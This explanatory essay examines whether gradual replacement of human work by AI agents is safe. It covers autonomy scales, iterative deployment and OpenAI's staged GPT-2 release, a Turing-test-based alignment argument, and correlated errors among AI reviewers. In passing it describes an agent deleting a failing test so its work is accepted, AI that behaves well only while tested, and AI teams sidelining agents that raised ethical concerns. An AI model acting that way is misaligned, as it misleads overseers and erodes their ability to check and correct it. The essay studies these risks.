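# Replacing human labour with AI step by step: is gradual growth in AI autonomy safe?

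## What gradual substitution means

Gradual substitution means moving tasks from people to AI systems a few at a time, in an organisation where both keep working. Software companies have taken it furthest. In 2023 their programmers asked chatbots for snippets of code and pasted them into their files. By late 2026 AI systems write most of the new code at leading AI companies, and the programmers mostly direct the systems and review their work.

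Many people find gradual substitution reassuring because, if AI takes over slowly and humans are present at every step, someone should notice problems and there should be time to fix them. Sceptics reply that good behaviour in the early steps may be poor evidence about the last ones, and that people could lose control of a firm or a government without any single step failing. Both sides talk about AI "taking over the work", a phrase that covers several different changes.

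A *joint system* is a group of people and AI systems that together produce one result, such as a hospital ward with diagnostic software or, at the largest scale, a whole economy. A *stage* is a period in which the division of work and authority inside a joint system stays roughly the same. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an *AI agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent can delete a file, for example, while a plain chatbot can only recommend deleting it. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues in practice and what the people responsible for it want. A misaligned system may still be competent, so better performance doesn't by itself make a system safe to leave unsupervised.

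Progress in AI is *continuous* if each new system is only a little more able than the last, and *sudden* if ability jumps a long way at once. Gradual substitution is a choice about how to use the technology, which a firm can make under either kind of progress. Continuous progress can also be fast. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company's models could complete software tasks in March 2024 that would take a person about four minutes, and two years later they could complete tasks that would take twelve hours. This 180-fold increase came from repeated doubling.

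### Capability, autonomy and share of the work

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when people let it try. *Autonomy* is how much people let it do without their approval. *Share of the work* is the portion of combined human and AI output that comes from AI. Each can rise without the others, but they tend to rise together, which is probably why people confuse them.

Suppose a company replaces last year's model with a much better one but keeps the same settings, so the agent still asks before every change. The agent's capability has increased, but its autonomy hasn't. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its argument on this separation, treating autonomy as a design decision that developers can make at any given level of capability. It also describes the opposite case, an agent that can do very little because its only tool is a calculator, but that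 runs in the background all day without supervision.

Autonomy can also rise while the model stays the same, because users get comfortable and switch off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, lengthened smoothly in late 2025, without jumps at new model releases. It concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it named the *deployment overhang*. The gap matters for safety because people can close it quickly by changing a setting, without any new research.

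AI's share of the work can grow without any system becoming more able or less supervised. If the same agent spreads from ten desks to a hundred under the same rules, AI does ten times as much work, and any undiscovered flaw in the agent would do more damage.

Each quantity needs its own measurement. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their models, measure capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes separate metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and how well people oversee it, because benchmarks may not reflect real-world automation. Autonomy is partly visible in the software around a model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score it by reading the code that runs an agent, without running the agent.

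Feng and colleagues propose a different test. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with more and more help from a standby user, until it passes a chosen threshold. The least help it needed to pass determines its level. The result doesn't show whether an agent failed alone because its developers built it to wait for permission or because it isn't good enough.

### Doing, checking and deciding

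The human role needs to be defined with the same care. In any joint system, somebody does the work, somebody checks it, and somebody decides what it is for. People who say that humans are "still involved" may mean any of these roles.

Usage data show that AI can take over most of the execution of a task while people keep most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The study left out agents that run unattended, which are a substantial part of the activity and presumably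 get less human planning.

When people stop doing the work, they lose wages, practice and some bargaining power. The firm can still recognise and refuse bad work, and it can go back to the old arrangement while its staff remember how. These abilities weaken with time, because reviewers learn to recognise mistakes largely by having made a few. Feng and colleagues count human deskilling among the harms that build up gradually.

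Losing the ability to check the work is more dangerous. People still set the goals, but they can't tell whether the work serves those goals, and they discover errors only through the damage. If the system is misaligned, no human check prevents it from acting on its own goals. Checking is part of *oversight*, people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. The *handover* is the point at which people let AI systems make consequential decisions that people can no longer check.

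If people stop deciding what a firm should aim for, it may pursue goals that no person chose, even when its code is flawless and passes every test. More checking won't help much, because reviewers check whether the work meets the goal, not whether the goal is right.

People may not lose the roles in that order. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human engineers to stop writing code, then to become a bottleneck because they can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. It expects their remaining advantage to be judgement about which problems matter. A firm in a hurry could get past the bottleneck by letting AI do the reviewing too. Its managers would then still set goals for the system, but no person would inspect it.

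### A scale for autonomy

Researchers have graded automation for decades, beginning with a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The car industry uses a similar scale for automated driving. Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses the same five levels.

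| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest, but doesn't act unasked | Run the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and carries out tasks alongside the user | Edit the plan and the results; take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work; asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, request changes, pause the agent |
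| 4 | Approver | Works alone; asks only when blocked or before consequential actions | Say yes or no; supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Read the logs; switch everything off |

To show that the levels don't depend on capability, the authors keep one agent's model and tools fixed and ask it at every level for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles. At level 3 the agent drafts the plan and asks the user which literature to explore further. At level 5 it returns a finished report.

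The user's move from consultant to approver is probably a bigger change than it looks. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from a report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The user now only approves a choice instead of helping to shape it, and the paper lists meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems at level 4.

In these definitions, a "user" is whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent. A low level of autonomy therefore guarantees human involvement only when the user is human. Two agents, for example, could collaborate closely at level 2 with no person present.

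### A department of 100 people

Suppose an insurance company has a software department of 100 people. Before the company adopts AI, 80 engineers write the code and review one another's changes, 15 people test new versions and keep the systems running, and 5 managers choose what to build. The figures are illustrative, and the headcount stays at 100 throughout so that the changes of role are easy to follow. A real firm might instead cut staff and keep its output the same. Most of the working practices in the example come from *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's account of how teams now use agents.

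Stage 1 is suggestion. The AI completes lines of code and answers questions, and an engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The AI writes perhaps a fifth of the code. People are the operators, and they do most of the work and all of the checking and deciding.

At stage 2, supervised action, agents edit files and run commands while an engineer divides up the work and approves anything consequential. AI writes about half the code. The engineers, now collaborators, still check every change, and managers still decide what to build. But the engineers have begun to check less carefully. Osmani says the typical failure of this arrangement is approval fatigue, in which every request starts to feel the same.

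Stage 3 is delegation. An engineer gives an AI agent a bounded task in the morning, such as building a page where customers can change their address, and gets the finished change back in the afternoon. The agent asks about preferences along the way, so engineers act as consultants. AI writes nine-tenths of the code. People check the work, though much of the evidence they look at, such as test results and screenshots, was produced by the agent. Managers choose the projects, and engineers decide what counts as finished.

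At stage 4 the department runs several hundred agents. People set measurable goals, such as halving the time it takes to process a claim, and the agents choose and carry out the tasks that will serve those goals. Other agents review the code. People see only the exceptions they listed in advance, such as changes to payments or customer records, and decide whether to approve them.

Stage 5 is AI management. A manager agent takes requests from the rest of the company, assigns them to other agents, approves new versions and sets the next quarter's goals. AI does the work, checks it and in effect makes the decisions. The 100 people only watch dashboards and hold an off switch, which they will hesitate to use because it would also stop the company from paying claims. Osmani writes that the current frontier has not reached this stage, since manager agents still bring some decisions back to a person.

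Real departments mix these arrangements, sometimes within one engineer's day, so each stage describes the most common pattern. AI's share of the code rises steeply from stage 1 to stage 3, by which point it is close to 100%. A company that published only that percentage would show little change after stage 3, even as AI took over checking and then decision-making.

### How far substitution has gone by late 2026

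Most of the published figures are of this kind. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google said AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The evidence for OpenAI is more anecdotal. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, Nolan (2026) reported what leading engineers at the two companies said about their own code. The share was lower in the wider industry. In a survey cited by EconoTimes, technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

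Less of the checking has moved to AI, and it is under strain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and compared those that had adopted them with those that hadn't yet. Agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output, because review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

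Some firms are already handing code review to AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged.

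On this evidence, the leading AI companies are at about stage 3, with some stage 4 practices. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, but that the company says no part of the work it measured runs fully autonomously. On the scale Anthropic used, "leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output.

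Most other kinds of work are at an earlier stage. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its public API in early 2026, and that no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

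## The case for steps: each stage teaches the next

Since the leading AI companies are only at about stage 3, the stages with the least human involvement are still ahead. Supporters of moving in steps see this as a chance to study how agents fail while the failures do little damage, and to fix the causes before agents run whole departments. AI companies call this approach *iterative deployment*. They release AI systems in steps and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer.

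### Why small failures might prevent large ones

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has built much of its safety strategy on this argument. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The statement argued that nobody can plan for AGI without practical experience, because most expert predictions about the field have been wrong. A company that developed AGI in private and released it all at once would be relying entirely on its own guesses about what could go wrong. By deploying weaker versions first, OpenAI hoped to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

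When a company releases a model, people use it in ways the developers did not foresee, and some of those uses go badly. The developers then turn the failures into tests and restrictions for the next model, as OpenAI did in 2026 after incidents led it to pause internal use of a new model.

OpenAI also wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". Society gets this benefit even if the developers learn nothing. For example, a regulator that has seen AI mishandle a few hundred insurance claims can write rules before AI handles millions of claims.

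Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) tied the argument to whether AI progress is sudden or continuous. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, little can be learned about it from today's systems, and the best a company can do is practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. If progress is continuous, the next system will resemble the current one, so the way to make it safe is to study what exists now. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second, and that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

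Gradual progress also matters because many researchers hope to use each generation of models to help align the next, for example by having a trusted older model check a newer one's work. This is plausible when the newer model is slightly more capable, but much less plausible when it is far more capable.

### Four conditions

The loop makes AI safer only if people notice the failures, the failures are survivable, the lessons still apply at the next stage, and there is time to act on them before that stage begins. The insurance company's software department shows how each condition could hold or fail.

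Suppose an agent at stage 2 edits the code that calculates payouts and mistakenly makes it round every claim down to the nearest hundred dollars. An engineer who reads the change will probably spot the error. At stage 4, another agent reviews the change, and the first person to notice may be a customer who checks the arithmetic. Some failures, such as a crash that takes down the website, are visible at any stage. Failures that look like normal operation are harder to learn from, and a firm may mistake their absence from its records for safety.

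AI developers have the same problem, since they see only what their early users do and report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. It suggests letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

The insurer can recover from the rounding error by restoring the old code and repaying its customers. It could also have tried the new code on one claim in a hundred first. But if an agent publishes customers' medical records, the insurer can't make them private again at any later stage.

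For an AI developer, there is a similar distinction between hosting a model and publishing its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but anyone who has copied the weights can keep running them. A staged release can also fail by accident. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that companies can responsibly move faster with closed deployment than with open deployment, because they have better options if something goes wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit critical of OpenAI's strategy, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety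 and alignment"* that developers should wait, because nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone.

Whether lessons carry over depends on how much changes between stages. Suppose that at stage 3 the insurer discovers that an agent got its work accepted by deleting a test the work had failed. The insurer then forbids agents to edit tests, and the rule remains useful at stage 4. But stage 4 agents also choose their own tasks. If they were told to halve claim-processing time, they might write software that quickly rejects complicated claims. Stage 3 would not have exposed that tendency, because people were still choosing the tasks.

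OpenAI accepts part of this point. Its 2025 statement describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company deploys very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar.

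Time is the easiest condition to put numbers on. If agents make a certain serious error once in every 10,000 code changes, and the department makes 500 changes a week, it should expect one such error about every 20 weeks. If managers move to the next stage after 10 weeks, there is only about a 39% chance that the error has happened at all. For a 95% chance, they would have to wait about 60 weeks. These figures assume that the errors are independent and all noticed. They also leave out the time needed to find the cause and fix it. If the AI supplier ships a new model during the wait, much of the counting has to start again.

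The department could learn faster by running ten times as many agents, which would cut the expected wait to two weeks. But its engineers would then read a much smaller fraction of the changes, and a flaw would reach more customers before anyone found it. Often a firm can get more time, or make better use of it, only by giving up some visibility or safety margin.

Research on the wider effects of a model is slower still, taking weeks, months and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A company that releases a new model every few months may therefore have to choose the next step before outsiders have finished studying the last one.

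### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made an early attempt at something like this with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). The company was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Over nine months it released four versions of increasing size, measured in *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

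| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four outside partners that studied the models. Each version was two to three times the size of the one before. In OpenAI's own report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that staggering the releases allowed time for risk analysis and let findings from smaller models inform decisions about larger ones.

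Some of the findings did bear on the decisions. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for *New York Times* articles. It said such results made it more cautious, and that misuse of the August model or a finding by a partner could still change its plan to release the largest one. In November it said it was more inclined to release the largest model because that model scored only 0.19 points above the previous one for credibility. It had also found "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in its monitoring.

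OpenAI monitored public forums, where it found people talking about misuse but no sign that they had the skills or plans to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. OpenAI was also losing control of the release schedule. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. If other organisations can build the same model, one cautious developer can delay its spread only until another releases a version.

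In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recast the GPT-2 decision as a product of the old belief in a sudden jump, which had led the company to treat its systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, objected publicly. He wrote, as Nolan reported, that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of this was based on thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly.

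Brundage's larger worry was that if a company treats past caution as a mistake because nothing bad happened, its staff will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they can delay a release. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, because using findings from small models to decide what to do with large ones is iterative deployment, even if it wasn't called that. However, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first withheld the full model and adopted the term "staged release" only in May. OpenAI's report describes staging as the approach from February on, but the release may have become iterative partly after it began.

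Mowshowitz points out that nobody knew in February 2019 what would happen if the full model became public, and that staging the release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop. That seems right, and a lack of harm afterwards wouldn't show that the caution was excessive.

But GPT-2 is weak evidence for iterative deployment, because nothing went seriously wrong. The release showed that a company can gather evidence between steps and use it, but not that it can catch a dangerous failure and correct it in time. Nor did the release make risks look any easier to forecast. In 2024 remarks quoted by Willison, Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the report, looked back on how hard it is to know when imagined risks will arrive and how severe they will be. He called this "a big problem" for anyone who uses such risks to justify policy in the present. OpenAI treats that uncertainty as a reason to learn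 by deploying, but it is an equally good reason to deploy slowly.

### Does deployment use up the time?

The argument so far assumes that deployment provides time. Critics reply that it also shortens the time available, because a successful product attracts money, talent and competitors, which all bring more dangerous systems closer.

Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, calls this "burning timeline". Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, around 2043. After a burst of new models, they moved the date to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted. Their revision is also poor evidence that the new models sped up progress, since the forecasters may have learned that AI was already further along than they thought.

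Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT's release in 2022 as a starting gun for a massive increase in the use of language models and spending on them. The release also brought OpenAI capital and helped turn it into a product company. All this would have happened whether AI progress was continuous or sudden, so OpenAI can't answer the objection by showing that progress is continuous.

Alexander reconstructs three of the replies that defenders of moving quickly give. One is that if careful developers have a two-year lead over rival companies, they should save it for the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers will have more relevant systems to study. If they slow down now, they will use up the lead studying chatbots.

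Another reply is that if researchers find the easy improvements in AI methods now, later progress will depend mainly on buying more chips, which is slow and easy to notice. Otherwise, an AI slightly smarter than people might find those improvements all at once and quickly become much smarter.

Another hope is that a frightening but limited accident could push governments and companies to act. Such a warning would do more good five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before.

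A related argument from 2023 is that an early start makes cooperation easier. With only a few leading developers, an agreement to slow down at a critical moment is at least imaginable. Each year of delay might add more companies and countries to the negotiation.

All of these replies involve giving up time now for time later. Suppose researchers who move fast lose six months at today's level of AI and gain three months with systems close to the dangerous level. The trade is worthwhile only if a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Later months probably are worth more, for the reason the defenders give, but nobody has measured how much more, or shown that moving fast provides the extra three months. The pace of the last steps may depend mostly on the technology, in which case no company can choose it.

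Alexander doubted that the trade would work. Leads had not lasted, as other developers had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months. Alignment researchers said existing systems already kept them fully occupied. The plan also relies on companies that race now becoming cautious later, when they would lose the most by it.

Alexander also noticed that OpenAI's argument, taken at face value, supports a much slower schedule than the company's own. A gradualist would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

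This looks like the most damaging version of the objection, because it accepts that learning from deployment is valuable. A firm like the insurer can adopt AI at its own pace with little effect on the race, although its fees help pay for the next model. A popular release from a leading developer produces evidence but also shortens the time left to use it. Slower or more limited releases would still produce much of the evidence but attract less money, so a company under commercial pressure is unlikely to choose them.

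### When the balance shifts

OpenAI's case for continued deployment is conditional. In its 2023 statement, the company listed possible downsides, including "accelerating an unsafe race", and said that the balance of upsides and downsides "could shift", in which case it would significantly change its plans. Soares (2023), in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, had told OpenAI that a draft of this sentence was too vague. The published version specified only that the plans were those "around continuous deployment".

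The 2025 statement gives more concrete alternatives to open release. If a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, OpenAI might test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI would still learn some of what an open release would reveal, and fewer people could misuse the model. Mowshowitz says iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" developers also use it to work out when to stop.

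By autumn 2026 OpenAI's leaders were urging more caution. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He also wrote, in a passage reproduced by Pedro (2026), that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that broader interventions were required. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing the most advanced AI through joint action by developers and governments. These proposals are some evidence against Alexander's fear that those racing to build AI would never turn cautious, but they are also an admission that one company can't secure the time it needs by itself.

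OpenAI also wants checks to begin earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It noted that rigorous safety arguments are difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If a model can already do serious harm during training, its developer can't wait for public deployment to reveal the problem, so the small failures have to happen inside the laboratory, where fewer people will see them.

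## The case for steps: replacing workers one at a time

Iterative deployment makes AI safer only if people learn from its failures, but another argument for gradual substitution does not depend on this. If an AI system behaves just like the worker it replaces, the rest of the organisation has no reason to behave differently. The firm can then replace its other workers in the same way, one at a time, and after the last replacement it should still treat its customers as it did when people ran it.

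The end point is a *machine organisation*, in which AI systems hold every position that affects what the organisation does. A few people may remain, such as the technicians who look after the computers. If the insurance company became a machine organisation overnight, customers would still file claims and suppliers would still send invoices. Prosecutors might be the first to notice a difference, when they investigated an illegal decision and found that no person had made it.

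### The Strong Turing Test

The online essay *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* presents this argument as a proof. It relies on a stricter form of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Language models can already pass the ordinary Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked as the human 73% of the time. Without that persona, the figure was 36%. Jones and Bergen say the test measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing.

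However, the interrogators were strangers, so GPT-4.5 only had to pass as a person, not as anyone they knew. The Strong Turing Test requires a copy of a particular person. It assumes that for any human H there is a machine m(H) that no detector can statistically tell apart from H based on their outputs. The detector can be any combination of people and machines that uses at most 10^30 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). It compares many runs of H with many runs of m(H), each lasting perhaps a year and starting in a different ordinary state, such as sleepy, distracted or slightly tipsy.

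The essay argues that such machines are possible because the brain computes some function, and other hardware could compute the same one. One commenter put the chance of an AI passing without help from a superintelligence at under 1%.

The essay counts an AI system as aligned if it leads to the same distribution of outcomes as the current human system of government would have. The proof then goes as follows:

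1. Make the most accurate possible AI copy of every person on Earth.
2. Put one copy in its original's place, starting at the top with, say, the US president.
3. Look for a statistically detectable difference in what happens to the world. If there is one, the rest of the world has worked as a detector, and the copy has failed the Strong Turing Test. That contradicts the assumption, so there is no such difference.
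4. Replace the next person and repeat, until copies hold every position with any control over the world.

This is a thought experiment that could work without anyone losing a job. A government could give the copies the information that officials receive and carry out the copies' decisions. Nobody has to run the test, because the proof assumes only that such copies can exist. A second version first replaces today's leaders with the best possible team of up to 10 billion humans, then replaces that team with copies.

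Step 3 is clever, because a flaw in a copy either affects somebody, who can then detect it, or makes no difference. But the essay goes from no detectable difference at each step to "exactly the same outcome" at the end, which is a different claim.

### How small differences add up

Cryptographers use proofs of the same shape. Irpan (2016), in *hybrid argument*, explains the method: to compare two things that are far apart, build a chain of intermediate cases between them and add up the differences between neighbours. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome when people fill every job, and Pₙ the probability after n replacements. Then

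Pₙ − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁)

because every term in the middle cancels. If no replacement shifts the probability by more than e, all n of them together can shift it by at most n × e. So 1,000 replacements that each shift it by 0.0001 can shift it by 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

Suppose the insurance company has 1,000 employees and wrongly rejects 10% of valid claims. If each replacement raises that rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the company will be wrongly rejecting 20% once it has replaced everyone.

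That is the worst case, in which every shift goes the same way. If the shifts were independent and equally likely to go up or down, most would cancel, and the typical total would be about √1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.3 percentage points. The size of the total therefore depends heavily on whether the replacements tend to err in the same direction.

The company would struggle to detect any one of these shifts. It would need to check about 140 million claims from before the replacement and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 10.01% at the usual 5% significance level. At a million claims a year, that would take 280 years. Detecting the full rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 claims on each side. So a company that compares each stage only with the previous one could miss the doubling, even though a clerk would find it in a few days by comparing current claims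 with the original records.

In cryptography the method works because e is so tiny that n × e is negligible. The Strong Turing Test doesn't guarantee this, despite its enormous computing limit. If replacing 8 billion people raised the probability of a major war from 10% to 20%, the average step could be as small as one part in 80 billion. A detector would need about 10^22 simulated histories of the world to notice it. 10^30 FLOP would allow about 100 million operations per history, far fewer than a phone can perform in a second. The essay acknowledges that a detector the size of the world is excessive and suggests watching only the interface around each person. That would take less computation, but it could still miss a tiny change in one person's behaviour.

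Another of Irpan's examples fits organisations well. A learner imitates an expert, and in each link of the chain the learner acts for one move longer before the expert takes over. The proof works only if the expert can recover from any single wrong move. In a firm, the remaining staff play the expert's part, and each replacement leaves fewer of them to correct mistakes.

### Three copies of one reviewer

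Suppose three people review every change to the insurer's payout code, each reaches the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Three identical copies of an AI reviewer with the same 10% error rate all make the same mistakes, so the majority is still wrong in 10% of cases.

The whole increase in errors comes from the second replacement. With one AI and two people, the majority is still wrong in 2.8% of cases, provided the AI's errors are independent of theirs. Adding a second identical copy raises the figure to 10%, because the two copies outvote the remaining person whenever they err. The third copy changes nothing. A firm that tested the first replacement carefully, found no difference and went ahead with the others would not have tested the step that raises the error rate.

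Exact copies of three different people would avoid this problem, because each would make a different person's mistakes. Firms instead buy several instances of one model, or perhaps models from several developers.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. This suggests that progress in AI won't solve the problem by itself.

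Later studies found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

The chance that two reviewers both miss the same problem has an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of language models. If the reviewers' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance is

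p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each have a 10% error rate, the chance that both err is 1% when they are independent and 10% when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' text answers, it is about 3.3%. They also judged claims by reading the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

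A larger panel of AI reviewers may also fail all together far more often than a firm would expect from checking them two at a time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs predicted. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so it is imprecise.

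Human reviewers aren't independent either, because they share training and find the same cases hard, so the 2.8% figure makes them look better than they are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a fairer comparison. Nine AI judges from seven model families labelled the logical relationship between pairs of sentences, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli estimated that human panels on the same kinds of task were worth 4.0 to 5.8. The "correct" label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the AI errors may have been reasonable disagreements. But the AI panel did no better on a test with fixed correct answers, where it was worth about 2.0 votes.

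These results suggest that if one model replaces 1,000 people, its small biases will probably push the outcome in the same direction across jobs. Their total effect in the earlier calculation is therefore likely to be closer to the 10-point worst case than to 0.3 points.

### Objections and replies

Readers of the essay also objected that an AI system might behave well only while people are testing it. The author replied that such a system fails the Strong Turing Test by definition, because the test covers every circumstance, including those in which nobody is looking. In this view the test is a mathematical criterion, like a centre of mass, and nobody has to carry it out. A critic answered that the point of a test is that you do it before it matters. If a bank teller passes a trustworthiness test and then empties the vault, it doesn't help the bank to say that the teller failed after all.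 The author's reply keeps the proof valid, but it gives an employer no way to know whether the proof applies to the system on offer.

Another reader worried about groups, because adding grains to a sandpile one at a time looks safe until the pile collapses. The reply was that a thousand piles built from the same well-mixed sand will all behave within the same range. That seems right for exact copies of human workers, since a crowd of copies would behave like the original crowd, including any tendency to riot. It doesn't follow for AI agents that have merely done well when tested individually.

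In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one setting, the agents formed a consulting firm and emailed one another about a client's problem, such as how a regional bank could raise its profits. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals served the business goals better but scored 0.48 lower on a 0-to-1 scale for following Anthropic's published ethical guidelines. Agents with narrow tasks tended not to consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them.

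The gap nearly disappeared with the newer Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and GPT models showed no consistent gap. The study also compared AI teams with a single agent, not with teams of people, and human firms have been known to sideline employees who object. So the study shows that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together, but not that AI teams behave worse than the human teams they might replace.

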